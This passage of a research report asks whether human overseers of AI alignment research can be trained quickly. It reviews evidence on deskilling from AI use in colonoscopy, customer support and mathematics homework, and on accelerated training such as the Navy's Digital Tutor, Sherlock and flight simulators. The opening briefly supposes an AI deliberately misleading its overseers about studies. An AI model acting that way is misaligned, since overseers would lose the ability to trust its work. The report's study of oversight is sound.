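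The gains are small and may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement. The help with evidence also stopped being useful once people had more practice. The larger problem for alignment research is that the confidence score will not flag studies about which the AI is confidently wrong or deliberately misleading. Jain and colleagues could tell that their score was fairly reliable because careful human raters had already established which sentences were accurate. A developer would need a similar set of alignment studies with known answers before it could rely on novices in this way, and it would need people with independent judgment to establish those answers.

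## Records from workplaces and courses that adopted AI

Most of the trials described so far lasted between an hour and a few weeks. Records from some hospitals, companies and colleges give an idea of what people can do without AI after months or years of ordinary use. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because most of these places did not randomly assign who would use AI.

### Doctors looking for precancerous growths

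In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of procedures in which she finds at least one. Some clinics now use AI systems that analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI then switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many procedures without it. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent). In the three months afterward, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648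 procedures they did without AI (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall. All the doctors had started using it, so there was no comparison group. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program that winter, on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, but they had also stopped screening, so their total workload may have grown much less than these figures suggest. The change in patients could matter more, if people from the waiting lists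 were less likely to have adenomas.

Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) writes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that some differences between the patients probably remain after the adjustment. She adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

The results from the days with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, no better than before they had AI. In earlier randomized trials, AI had raised detection by about eight points. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, but a change in patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues later described the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

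*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian trial that comes closest to replicating the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimeters across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. The interval for the change in the odds of finding one, from the first stage to the last, runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so a loss as large as the one in the Polish study looks unlikely.

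Both results could still be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last stage, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. In an experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was on, and a habit like that might fade once they stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes small growths, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so the adenomas they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones. Even a temporary loss would matter to an overseer who used an AI assistant every day, because she would be in the Polish doctors' position.

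### Support agents during outages

The most encouraging record comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond analyzed about three million chats by 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large American software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an AI tool that read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average. With the tool, they solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 percent more.

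Agents who had the tool from their first day solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months. Agents who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. This four- to fivefold difference is not a compression factor, because the first group was still using the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling the pattern a learning curve, because the agents may just have been following the tool's suggestions. Managers also chose who got the tool, and the agents they chose were already somewhat faster on average.

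Sometimes the software failed and the suggestions stopped. These outages resemble the experiments in which researchers took the AI away, except that they were unplanned, so agents could not prepare for them or save easy chats for them. Agents carried on with the same job and stayed more productive than they had been before they first got the tool, so they apparently kept part of the gain. If the tool had only been telling them what to write, they should have dropped back to their old speed.

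The support agents kept more of their improvement during outages if they had used the tool for longer, as one would expect if they were learning from it. Those who had followed its suggestions more closely also kept more, though they may just have been more conscientious. Because agents get faster with experience even without the tool, the comparison has to allow for time in the job, as the main estimates in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study do. Outages could also distort the comparison if they tended to happen at unusually quiet times.

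Part of what the agents learned was tacit knowledge. The AI company had trained the tool on past chats, marking those of the best agents, and less skilled agents came to write more like the best ones. The tool also improved the English of agents outside the United States, so some of the improvement that remained during outages may have been better phrasing. This is good evidence that AI can pass on experts' habits to novices. But the company had many chats and knew whether each had solved the customer's problem, while alignment has no comparable record of which judgments were right.

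An outage also shows only how people manage without advice, whereas an overseer has to cope with bad advice. The study's evidence on that is less reassuring. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems with the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied, yet these agents followed its suggestions more and more.

### Students who could copy the problem into a chatbot

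Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared the time students spent on word problems, which can be pasted into a chatbot, with the time spent on graph problems, which were much harder to hand over because students have to read and move things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9 percent among college students, 31.3 percent among high school students and 9.0 percent among middle school students, with no clear change among fifth graders.

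To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers looked at a placement test on the same platform, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide where students start in mathematics. Some students take it at home and others under supervision. The time spent on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems at home but did not fall under supervision, which is hard to explain if students had become more efficient.

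The proctored tests also measured retention, because students usually take the test, practice on the platform and then take it again. In these later tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems over the same 11 quarters. If students had previously answered 70 percent of the word problems correctly, that drop would lower their score to about 64 percent. The interval runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds, so the true effect could be very small.

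Three features of the design support a causal reading:

- Supervision meant that students could not easily use AI during the test, so the scores reflect what they could do alone.
- The analysis used only questions that ALEKS had assigned at random, about one in 30. It normally chooses questions to suit what a student seems to know. If chatbots had made students look stronger than they were, they would have got different questions, and their scores would not have been comparable with those of earlier students.
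- Anything that made students worse at mathematics in general, such as disrupted schooling, should have affected graph problems too.

However, ALEKS assigned questions at random but did not randomize AI use. Nobody observed who used a chatbot, and the study times and test results come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not link a student's copied homework to that student's wrong answers. The results could have another cause, such as a decline in reading ability, which might have hurt students more on word problems than on graph problems.

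In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 percent relative to graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use is the only explanation they can find for the whole pattern. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during tests at home, but other students' worse results under supervision could have a separate cause. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study's explanation is more believable because it fits the randomized trials in which people who got answers from AI later did worse alone.

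### What the AI provided and how people found their mistakes

| Who | What the AI gave them | How they could find out they were wrong | Later work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors with long experience | A mark on the screen, with no reasons | A laboratory could check what they removed, but they rarely heard about what they had missed | Worse, perhaps for other reasons |
| Support agents, both new and experienced | A suggested reply and links to documents | The customer still had the problem, and a manager met each agent weekly | Better than before they had AI |
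| College students | Probably a full answer, with reasons if they asked | The platform marked the answer, even if a chatbot had written it | Worse on word problems |

The support agents had the best conditions for learning. The suggestions rarely included reasons, but each was an example of what a good agent might write, and the linked documents could explain the fix. Agents then saw how the customer responded. They still had to work alone at times, because the tool made no suggestion when it had too little data about a problem. The students also got quick feedback, but if they had pasted in a chatbot's answer, that feedback showed only whether the chatbot was right.

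The three records differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. An overseer's assistant could explain its answers, unlike the doctors' AI, but the feedback she received would be more like the doctors'. A doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out unless the patient develops cancer years later.

### Losing a skill and never forming it

The Polish study, now a standard warning about AI and expertise, concerns experts who may have lost a skill, while the just-in-time assumption is about novices, who may never gain one. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill, calls the first problem "deskilling" and the second "never-skilling". Experts who lose a skill may be able to recover it with practice, but deskilling would still hurt a developer that relied on its existing experts to teach newcomers and mark their work.

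Never-skilling is harder to detect. Researchers can compare an expert with her own past performance, but a novice has no earlier skill to lose, and she may improve while learning much less than she would have without AI. Suppose a trainee finds 20 percent of planted flaws at the start and 35 percent after a year with an AI assistant, while similar trainees without an assistant reach 50 percent. Researchers who tested only her would see the improvement and miss the shortfall.

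The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before it began. They found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9 percent of procedures before using AI, 39.5 percent while using it, and 36.3 percent after it was removed. By the last stage, though, they were seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no clear change from the first stage. So AI helped these doctors while they had it but left no detectable gain, even though about 17 months had passed between the first and last stages.

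The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI, so it cannot show whether AI hindered the seven doctors' learning. They may have had little left to learn, since trainees in another study stopped improving after about 300 procedures. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage, too few to say much about them.

The outage evidence has a similar gap. It compares agents with their own performance before they had the tool, so it mostly covers people who had first done the job alone, rather than people who had the tool from their first day. The mathematics study comes closest to testing for never-skilling, because it compares students who learned after chatbots arrived with earlier students who learned the same material without them. Its result is the least favorable to the just-in-time assumption, though many of those students probably cared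 more about finishing their homework than about learning.

Prior ability also seems to affect what people gain. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study in which doctors who already found many adenomas got better at working without AI, while those who found few did not clearly improve. Similarly, among the patent lawyers, only the seniors gained. Among the support agents, by contrast, the weakest gained most while they had the tool, but their work had far more settled answers to copy.

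Some doctors want trainees to practice regularly without AI. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees who wait for the AI to mark a growth may never learn to search the bowel properly. In another letter, titled after the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) are less worried. They think doctors may be shifting their attention to other useful parts of the job, as people did with calculators. But they too recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A developer could do the same for trainee overseers, though this would take up some of the time it hoped AI would save.

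## Training programs that replaced years of job experience

The best historical support for training overseers late comes from military programs whose graduates matched or beat people with years on the job. The computer tutors in these programs predate chatbots and taught people to find faults in equipment, a task somewhat like finding flaws in research.

### The Navy's Digital Tutor

In 2007 the US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began exploring computer tutoring for the sailors who maintain ships' computers and networks. DARPA wanted recruits to acquire in 16 weeks the skill that technicians normally pick up over years at sea. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes the resulting Digital Tutor and the tests run by an outside evaluator, the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fletcher and Morrison worked.

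The developers started with human tutors. They asked experts to tutor a student for half an hour, and chose 24 who knew part of the field well and were good at one-on-one teaching. These experts taught nearly the whole course to a small group of recruits while the developers recorded them. About half the project's money went into this stage. Authors, most of them the same tutors, then worked with engineers to turn the recordings into software.

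A sailor using the Digital Tutor worked on the same systems she would find on a ship. The software followed her steps, inferred what she had misunderstood and chose her next problem. It asked her why a fix had worked and questioned right answers as well as wrong ones, but rarely gave an answer or a direct hint. After six hours of this, she had a two-hour study hall with a Navy instructor.

Much of the speed came from the course and its expert teachers. In 2009, before most of the software existed, 12 recruits taught by the human experts competed against 12 technicians with an average of 7.2 years' experience. The recruits averaged 121 points on troubleshooting and the technicians 89, a difference that could be due to chance. The software mainly let the Navy repeat the course without the 24 experts. Similarly, the GRE tutors offered cheaper teaching rather than faster learning.

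### Graduates against technicians with nine years at sea

The main test, in 2012, compared three groups of 12 people. One group had just finished the Digital Tutor course. Another had an average of 9.6 years in the fleet, and their commands had picked them as especially capable. The third had completed a 35-week classroom course. Participants worked in teams of three for troubleshooting and security, so each group had only four teams.

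| Group | Faults attempted | Faults solved | Security exercise | Interview (0 to 5) | Written test (about 350 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | 140 | 104 | 44% | 2.65 | 272 |
| Fleet, 9.6 years | 100 | 52 | 69% | 1.93 | 132 |
| Classroom, 35 weeks | 87 | 33 | 45% | 2.11 | 164 |

The Digital Tutor teams also left behind fewer harmful changes, 0.30 per problem compared with 0.98 for the fleet teams. Fletcher and Morrison put their troubleshooting advantage over the fleet teams at 4.19 SD, but that figure is based on team totals, which vary less than individual scores, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.3 SD gains from tutoring trials.

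The graduates were clearly good at this test, but it is less clear that they had the equivalent of nine years' experience. The test problems came from a file of more than 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent ashore because their own technicians could not solve the problems. They were therefore a good measure of the skills the Navy was missing, but they were also problems that years at sea had often failed to teach people to solve. The written test covered the field broadly, while technicians on large ships often specialize. In an earlier test, sailors with only four weeks of the Digital Tutor had outscored the Navy's instructors on written questions.

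*An analysis of personalized learning systems for Navy training and education settings* (Robbins, 2016), a master's thesis by a Navy commander, concludes that the comparison with the fleet cannot support the claim about years of experience. Robbins gives more weight to the comparison with the classroom group, who, like the graduates, were fresh from a course and used to being tested. The interview scores also count against the claim. A score of 5 meant knowing as much about a topic as the interviewers, who were senior technicians, and the graduates averaged just over half that.

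The security exercise was the exception to the graduates' success. They did no better than the classroom group and seemingly worse than the fleet, though with four teams a side the gap to the fleet could be chance. The Navy had recalled the main security expert shortly after the human-taught course began. The substitutes knew less and were less skilled tutors, so the recruits, and later the Digital Tutor's users, got much of the material as lectures. Fletcher and Morrison blame the expert's absence for the poor result. If they are right, the method worked only where an expert had first taught the subject well.

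### What happened on the job

The later evidence is mixed. A civilian version of the course trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed and few with any technical background. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who looked for technical work had found it, at a median salary of $73,000. Fletcher and Morrison say this is roughly what a network administrator with three to five years' experience earned. There was no comparison group, but employers had a financial stake in judging the graduates accurately.

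The Navy began using the Digital Tutor in 2015, as part of a 27-week course that replaced 37 weeks of ordinary training for some recruits. Acuitus, the company that developed the tutor, says on its *Our programs* page that graduates generally became the "go-to" technician on their ship within months.

A 2016 Navy survey found no advantage in job performance for graduates of the Digital Tutor course. Robbins reports that the survey covered 58 of these graduates, 59 graduates of the ordinary course, and their supervisors, who rated them on 33 important tasks. The supervisors gave the Digital Tutor graduates an average of 2.9 and the others 3.3. The difference was statistically significant on only four tasks, all of which favored the ordinary course. The Digital Tutor course also cost about $88,000 per student, compared with $56,000 for the ordinary course.

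Robbins warns that the supervisors may have been biased because they knew which course each sailor had taken. They were also rating everyday work, in which a rare and difficult fault may never come up. Still, the survey is the only one of these comparisons made on the job, and it does not show graduates arriving with the equivalent of years of extra experience. The program's graduates rated their own proficiency at 3.6, well above their supervisors' rating, while graduates of the ordinary course rated themselves at 3.4, almost the same as their supervisors did.

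### Sherlock and the rare fault

The Air Force's Sherlock, from the 1980s, addressed a narrower problem. Technicians who maintained F-15 fighters used a large test station to check the aircraft's electronic parts. The hardest part of their job was finding the fault when the station itself broke down, which happened so rarely that they got little practice. Sherlock simulated the station, gave technicians one such fault after another, and offered hints when they got stuck.

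The Air Force tested an electronic troubleshooting tutor at two F-15 bases. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* reports that 16 airmen with a little over two years' experience spent an average of 20 hours with the tutor. A comparison group with about three years' experience continued normal on-the-job training. The tutored group improved significantly more and came close to technicians with more than nine years' experience. A test six months later confirmed the gains. This is better evidence of retention than most chatbot trials have produced, although the airmen had presumably kept working on the same equipment.

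According to Fletcher and Morrison, 20 to 25 hours of Sherlock equaled four years on the job for improvement on difficult and rarely occurring diagnostic tasks, not for the whole job. People usually repeat the claim without that limit. The airmen already knew the equipment, the vocabulary and the routine work, and Sherlock added the skills they would have been slow to learn through ordinary work.

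Shute (1991) reviewed controlled evaluations of four early tutors, including Sherlock and two that taught programming, and concluded that all four sped up learning without lowering the final standard. An evaluation of a second version of Sherlock also tested whether skills transferred to an invented test station nicknamed Frankenstation. The tutored airmen again did better than the others, but the new station was still a familiar kind of machine with a deliberately planted fault.

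### ShadowBox and agreement with experts

Overseeing research also requires judgments beyond finding faults, such as deciding which of several experiments to believe. ShadowBox is the program that comes closest to training this sort of judgment. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, runs the company behind it. The trainee reads a scenario that stops at a decision, ranks the options from best to worst and writes down her reasons. She then sees how a small panel of experts ranked the same options, and why, and notes what she missed. The experts don't need to be present, so a few hours of their time can serve any number of trainees.

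Two evaluations tested ShadowBox with troops learning to handle encounters with civilians without causing resentment. In one, 59 Marines had three hours of paper-based training, and their rankings matched the experts' rankings 28 percent better than a control group's did. In the other, 30 soldiers trained for an hour on a tablet and improved by 21 percent. Both results were statistically significant.

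These scores measure agreement with the panel, and neither evaluation observed whether the troops' encounters with civilians went better. In *Situational Judgement Tests vs. ShadowBox*, Klein distinguishes his method from the multiple-choice tests that employers have long used to select staff, which score candidates by how closely their answers match experts'. Including reasons makes ShadowBox a richer exercise, but its scores, like those of the employers' tests, are only as good as the experts.

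How much that matters depends on the field. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn that a person's reasoning can be coherent but unrelated to performance, and give the example of an astrologer. A novice could learn to rank horoscopes exactly as a panel of astrologers would. Alignment researchers are in a much better position than astrologers, but nobody has checked most of their judgments against outcomes. ShadowBox could quickly teach a newcomer to think more like today's experts. That would help the newcomer avoid mistakes the experts already recognize, but might also pass on any mistakes the experts share.

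### The compression factors these programs imply

Dividing the ordinary time by the program's time gives very different factors, depending on the comparison.

| Comparison | Ordinary time | Program's time | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock and job experience | 4 years (about 8,000 working hours) | 20 to 25 hours | 320 to 400 |
| Digital Tutor graduates and fleet technicians | 9.6 years (499 weeks) | 16 weeks | 31 |
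| Digital Tutor and classroom course | 35 weeks | 16 weeks | 2.2 |
| The Navy's later courses | 37 weeks | 27 weeks | 1.4 |

The two largest figures assume that people needed all their time on the job to reach their level of skill. If the fleet technicians had reached their level after three years and then stopped improving, the factor of 31 would fall to about 10. The classroom group's results also cast doubt on the figures. Its members scored higher than the fleet technicians in the interviews and on the written test, so the same arithmetic would give 35 weeks of lectures and laboratory work a compression factor of 14. A more likely explanation for those scores is that years at sea are a slow way to prepare for interviews and written tests.

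How much Sherlock compressed experience depends on how many of those 8,000 hours taught anything relevant. If a technician spent an hour a week on difficult faults, four years would contain about 200 hours of useful practice, and Sherlock would have compressed them by a factor of 8 to 10.

The comparison between courses is fairer, but 2.2 is probably too low for troubleshooting, because the Digital Tutor graduates also did much better than the classroom group. The last factor may be too high if the supervisors were right that graduates of the shorter course were slightly worse. In the earlier timing calculation, training full overseers required a factor of 3.4 to finish within 17 months and 16 to finish within six. A planner could therefore use the Navy's results to argue that both plans are easy or that both are impossible.

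These figures still offer a good argument for the just-in-time assumption, because years of experience can contain very few instructive hours. If an alignment researcher spends most of her years waiting for experiments, fixing code and attending meetings, a course built from finished studies might teach her judgment much faster. It could even remove some of the waiting that seemed impossible to speed up, because she could predict the result of an old project and check it immediately.

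### Why compression worked, and whether alignment research allows it

Trainees could practice on rare problems often because the Navy had 20,000 trouble reports and Sherlock's designers could simulate a breakdown whenever they wanted. Alignment has no such archive, though developers could start one by recording every flaw that a reviewer finds in an AI-produced study. They could also plant flaws in studies, as Leike suggested. But the archive would contain only flaws that someone had caught or thought of. The Navy's file also included faults that a ship's technician had missed, because the network still didn't work, whereas a flawed study that everyone accepts produces no such visible failure.

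The problems also had known answers, and trainees quickly found out whether they were right. On a real network, a repair either restores service or doesn't. The mechanical parts of reviewing are similar, so a tutor could drill trainees on hundreds of errors that a rerun can confirm. A tutor could also give instant feedback on whether ten studies together justify deploying a system, but that feedback would show only whether the trainee agreed with the tutor.

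Someone had recorded what the experts knew. Simons and Richards (2023) describe cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for drawing out what skilled people notice and how they decide, and say that training based on it has measurably sped up the development of expertise. These methods revealed the cues that the neonatal nurses used. Alignment researchers could do the same now, and this is probably the easiest condition to meet. But it requires experts, and the security exercise suggests how much a course can lose when even one is unavailable.

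Finally, the designers knew what job they were training people for. Fletcher and Morrison say that how well training works depends heavily on accurately analyzing the work people will do. The Navy could list the tasks, and graduates would work with the same kinds of systems on board. But the overseer's job that Bowkis and colleagues describe keeps changing. The conditions for compression mostly hold, or could be made to hold, for the mechanical parts of reviewing, but they mostly don't hold for deciding what the evidence means, and a better tutor would not change that by itself.

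The Digital Tutor also took years to prepare. The Navy and DARPA began in 2007, and the complete 16-week course had its main test in 2012. AI can now write software and practice problems far faster than DARPA's engineers could, so a new tutor should take less than five years. But AI cannot speed up the expert teaching that the developers need to record, or supply reliable answers to problems that nobody has solved. A crash course in overseeing alignment research could therefore train people quickly only if someone had started preparing it well before they arrived.

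### Replacing 11,000 air traffic controllers

In August 1981 the United States had to replace experts quickly without such a tutor. Most of the country's air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed about 11,000 of them, roughly 70 percent of the workforce, and barred them from being rehired. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cut the number of flights and handled the rest with supervisors, military controllers and the controllers who had stayed at work.

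The FAA expected to restore its staffing in about two years, but it took closer to ten. Instructors at its academy in Oklahoma City taught recruits the basics, and most of the remaining training took place at the airports and control centers where the recruits would work. Each trainee directed real traffic there while a qualified controller sat beside her, ready to take over. The system also depended on these qualified controllers to keep it running.

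Training a controller usually took two to four years, but hiring, budgets, trainees who failed and growing traffic stretched the recovery to ten. Even so, the FAA had advantages that an AI developer would lack: an academy, a settled curriculum, clear rules about how far apart planes must stay, and thousands of remaining experts whose competence nobody doubted.

A developer short of overseers would face the same competition for its experts' time on a smaller scale. If ten experienced overseers each spent half their time training two newcomers, the developer would gain 20 trainees but lose half its capacity to review research until they qualified. AI tutors could ease this by taking over the basic teaching, as the academy did. They could not replace the qualified overseer supervising each trainee's work until someone had established that the tutors' judgment was good enough. In the meantime,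 the developer could slow its deployments, as the FAA cut flights.

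## Simulator training of judgment in aviation and medicine

Pilots and surgeons rely on simulators to prepare for failures that they can't safely practice with real passengers or patients. A course for overseers would have the same difficulty, since no developer should release a dangerous system to see whether a trainee notices. Researchers have studied for decades how much simulator practice carries over to real work. Their results differ considerably between procedures, which are known sequences of steps for known situations, and judgment, which people need to recognize a situation and to act when no procedure fits it.

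### How much real flying a simulator replaces

Aviation researchers rate a training device by the flying it saves:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (flight hours needed without the device − flight hours needed with it) ÷ hours spent in the device

If a student normally needs 40 flight hours to pass but needs only 35 after 10 hours in a simulator, the ratio of flight hours saved to simulator hours is 5/10, or 0.5.

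In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) measured the ratio with beginners at the University of Illinois. The students spent 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a ground-based simulator of a light aircraft, while also taking lessons in a real aircraft. The table covers the 46 students who passed the final flight check for a private pilot's certificate.

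| Hours in the trainer | Average flight hours | Flight hours saved | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Saved by each extra trainer hour since the row above | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – | 45.42 |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 43.26 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 45.62 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 48.93 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, but the last four saved less than one. This is probably because students quickly learned what the trainer could teach, such as reading the instruments and doing things in the right order. Further sessions mostly repeated this, and students still had to learn the rest in the air. Povenmire and Roscoe add that a student needed about 25 hours just to cover everything on the test, however fast she learned. This minimum resembles the fixed part of an overseer's training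 in the earlier timing calculation.

Total training hours matter most to a developer that is short of time. Three hours in the trainer shortened the whole course by about two hours, a compression factor of 1.05, while eleven hours lengthened it by three and a half. A device that lengthens training can still be worth using if it is cheaper or safer than the real thing. At Illinois, an hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft $22, so each additional trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 0.73 hours of flying. The savings fell below that threshold between the fourth and fifth hours.

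These results come from small groups and a simple machine. When Povenmire and Roscoe instead estimated when each student had reached the passing standard, the averages were similar, but the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. The same type of trainer had saved more flying in an experiment three years earlier. That difference could also be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected the instructors had grown tired of machines that kept breaking down. The ratio therefore depends on the teachers and the course as well as the device.

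The equivalent measure for overseers would be the number of expert-supervised real assessments a trainee could skip after practicing on prepared cases. If the benefit of additional practice shrinks as it did at Illinois, a few weeks of cases could be very useful, but a year of them might take longer than learning on real assessments.

### Airline pilots who qualify in a simulator

An experienced airline pilot can earn a type rating, the qualification to fly a particular model of airliner, entirely in an advanced simulator. Her first flight in the real aircraft may then carry passengers, with a training captain beside her. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* (2018) describes an earlier trial in which six pilots earned a rating on a twin-engine turboprop after training only in a simulator that imitated motion without the usual moving platform.

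Pilots who earn a type rating in a simulator already know how to fly, and the simulator teaches them how the new aircraft differs from the old one. Similarly, the Air Force technicians who used Sherlock knew the ordinary work before they practiced on rare faults. The type rating is therefore a good precedent for quickly retraining an experienced alignment researcher to judge a new kind of study, but a much weaker one for training someone who has never done research.

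Regulators disagree about how much real flying a beginner needs. In 2006 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, introduced the multi-crew pilot license. It allows someone to work as an airliner's copilot after at least 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators. The United States later adopted a stricter rule, which generally requires airline copilots to have 1,500 flight hours, with lower minimums for military pilots and graduates of approved aviation programs. European pilots need 1,500 hours for a full airline license but can work before they get it. Eight of the 26 professional pilots in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* had fewer than 1,500 hours.

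The American rule followed the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, the crew pulled back on the controls during a stall, overriding an automatic safety system. Pilots normally recover from a stall by lowering the nose, because the wing has lost much of its lift. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have barred either of them from flying. Their long experience had evidently not prepared them for a situation they had rarely or never met in flight.

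That does not show that 240 hours is enough, and accident records cannot easily show whether it is. *Effects of unexpected event urgency* gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. At that rate, 1,000 new copilots who each made 500 flights a year would be expected to have about one fatal accident every 14 years. Finding out whether one route to the license was somewhat more dangerous than the other would take decades. A developer decides only occasionally whether to deploy a new AI system, so it would learn even more slowly from its overseers' results.

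### Emergencies that pilots do not see coming

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

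The pilots evidently knew the procedures, since they had just carried them out perfectly, but they had trouble recognizing when to use them. Geven says that ordinary drills never give pilots practice at recognizing an emergency in the many forms it can take. All 18 pilots would have scored perfectly on a test made up of the usual drills, so the test would not have revealed the problem.

An overseer's training could easily have the same fault. If every exercise asks a trainee to find the flaw in a study, she knows there is one, and after a few weeks she may know what kind to expect. At work, she has to decide for herself which of the next 20 studies deserves a closer look.

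Part of the pilots' difficulty would not apply to overseers, who usually have hours or days to respond. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety nonprofit, reports on research by a pilot trainer named Gillen, who says a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. That much time can be decisive in a cockpit. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that startled or surprised pilots may abandon procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind.

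Recognizing the problem matters at any speed, though. In Gillen's simulator tests, crews trained for startling events did equally well at high and low altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the best predictor of success in the high-altitude scenario was whether the crew identified the problem, because a wrong first decision tends to make things worse quickly. An overseer who mistakes a biased evaluation for a sound one may likewise spend the rest of her time on the wrong questions.

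Practice can improve recognition. Researchers in the Netherlands had 20 airline pilots practice engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft that most of them did not know well. Half of the pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated each failure several times in a row. The other half practiced the same failures in a mixed order, with different winds and timing, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

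All the pilots then faced a takeoff in which one engine gradually lost power, followed by a partial loss of the rudder. They had practiced the two failures separately but not together. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control of the aircraft.

The difference is large, but the groups were small and the test came soon after the practice, so the result is weak evidence about retention. The benefit also seems to have been fairly specific. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem neither group had practiced, and the two groups did about equally well. Variety apparently helped the pilots understand how uneven engine thrust affects an aircraft, but did not make them better at handling surprises in general.

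The pilots with varied practice also took longer to identify some failures during training. Someone comparing the groups at that stage might have chosen the predictable drills, as in the chemical plant experiment. A developer that starts training late will be under particular pressure to make this mistake, because predictable exercises produce good scores sooner.

Varying the training scenarios also has limits. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for any set of procedures to cover. They also expect surprises to become rarer and less alike as automation improves. They therefore treat expertise in judgment separately from expertise in flying. The Flight Safety Foundation similarly notes that pilots routinely practice for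 engine fires and loss of cabin pressure, but recent accident records mostly contain highly unusual events.

If the same thing happens in alignment research, training overseers on old mistakes will become less useful with each generation of AI systems, however good the tutor is.

### Medical procedures and medical decisions

The evidence that simulators teach medical procedures is very strong. In 2011 David Cook and colleagues combined 609 studies of simulation in the health professions. People who practiced on simulators scored more than one standard deviation higher on tests of knowledge and skill than people who had no training. The gain was about 0.8 standard deviations in how they worked with real patients and 0.5 in patient outcomes.

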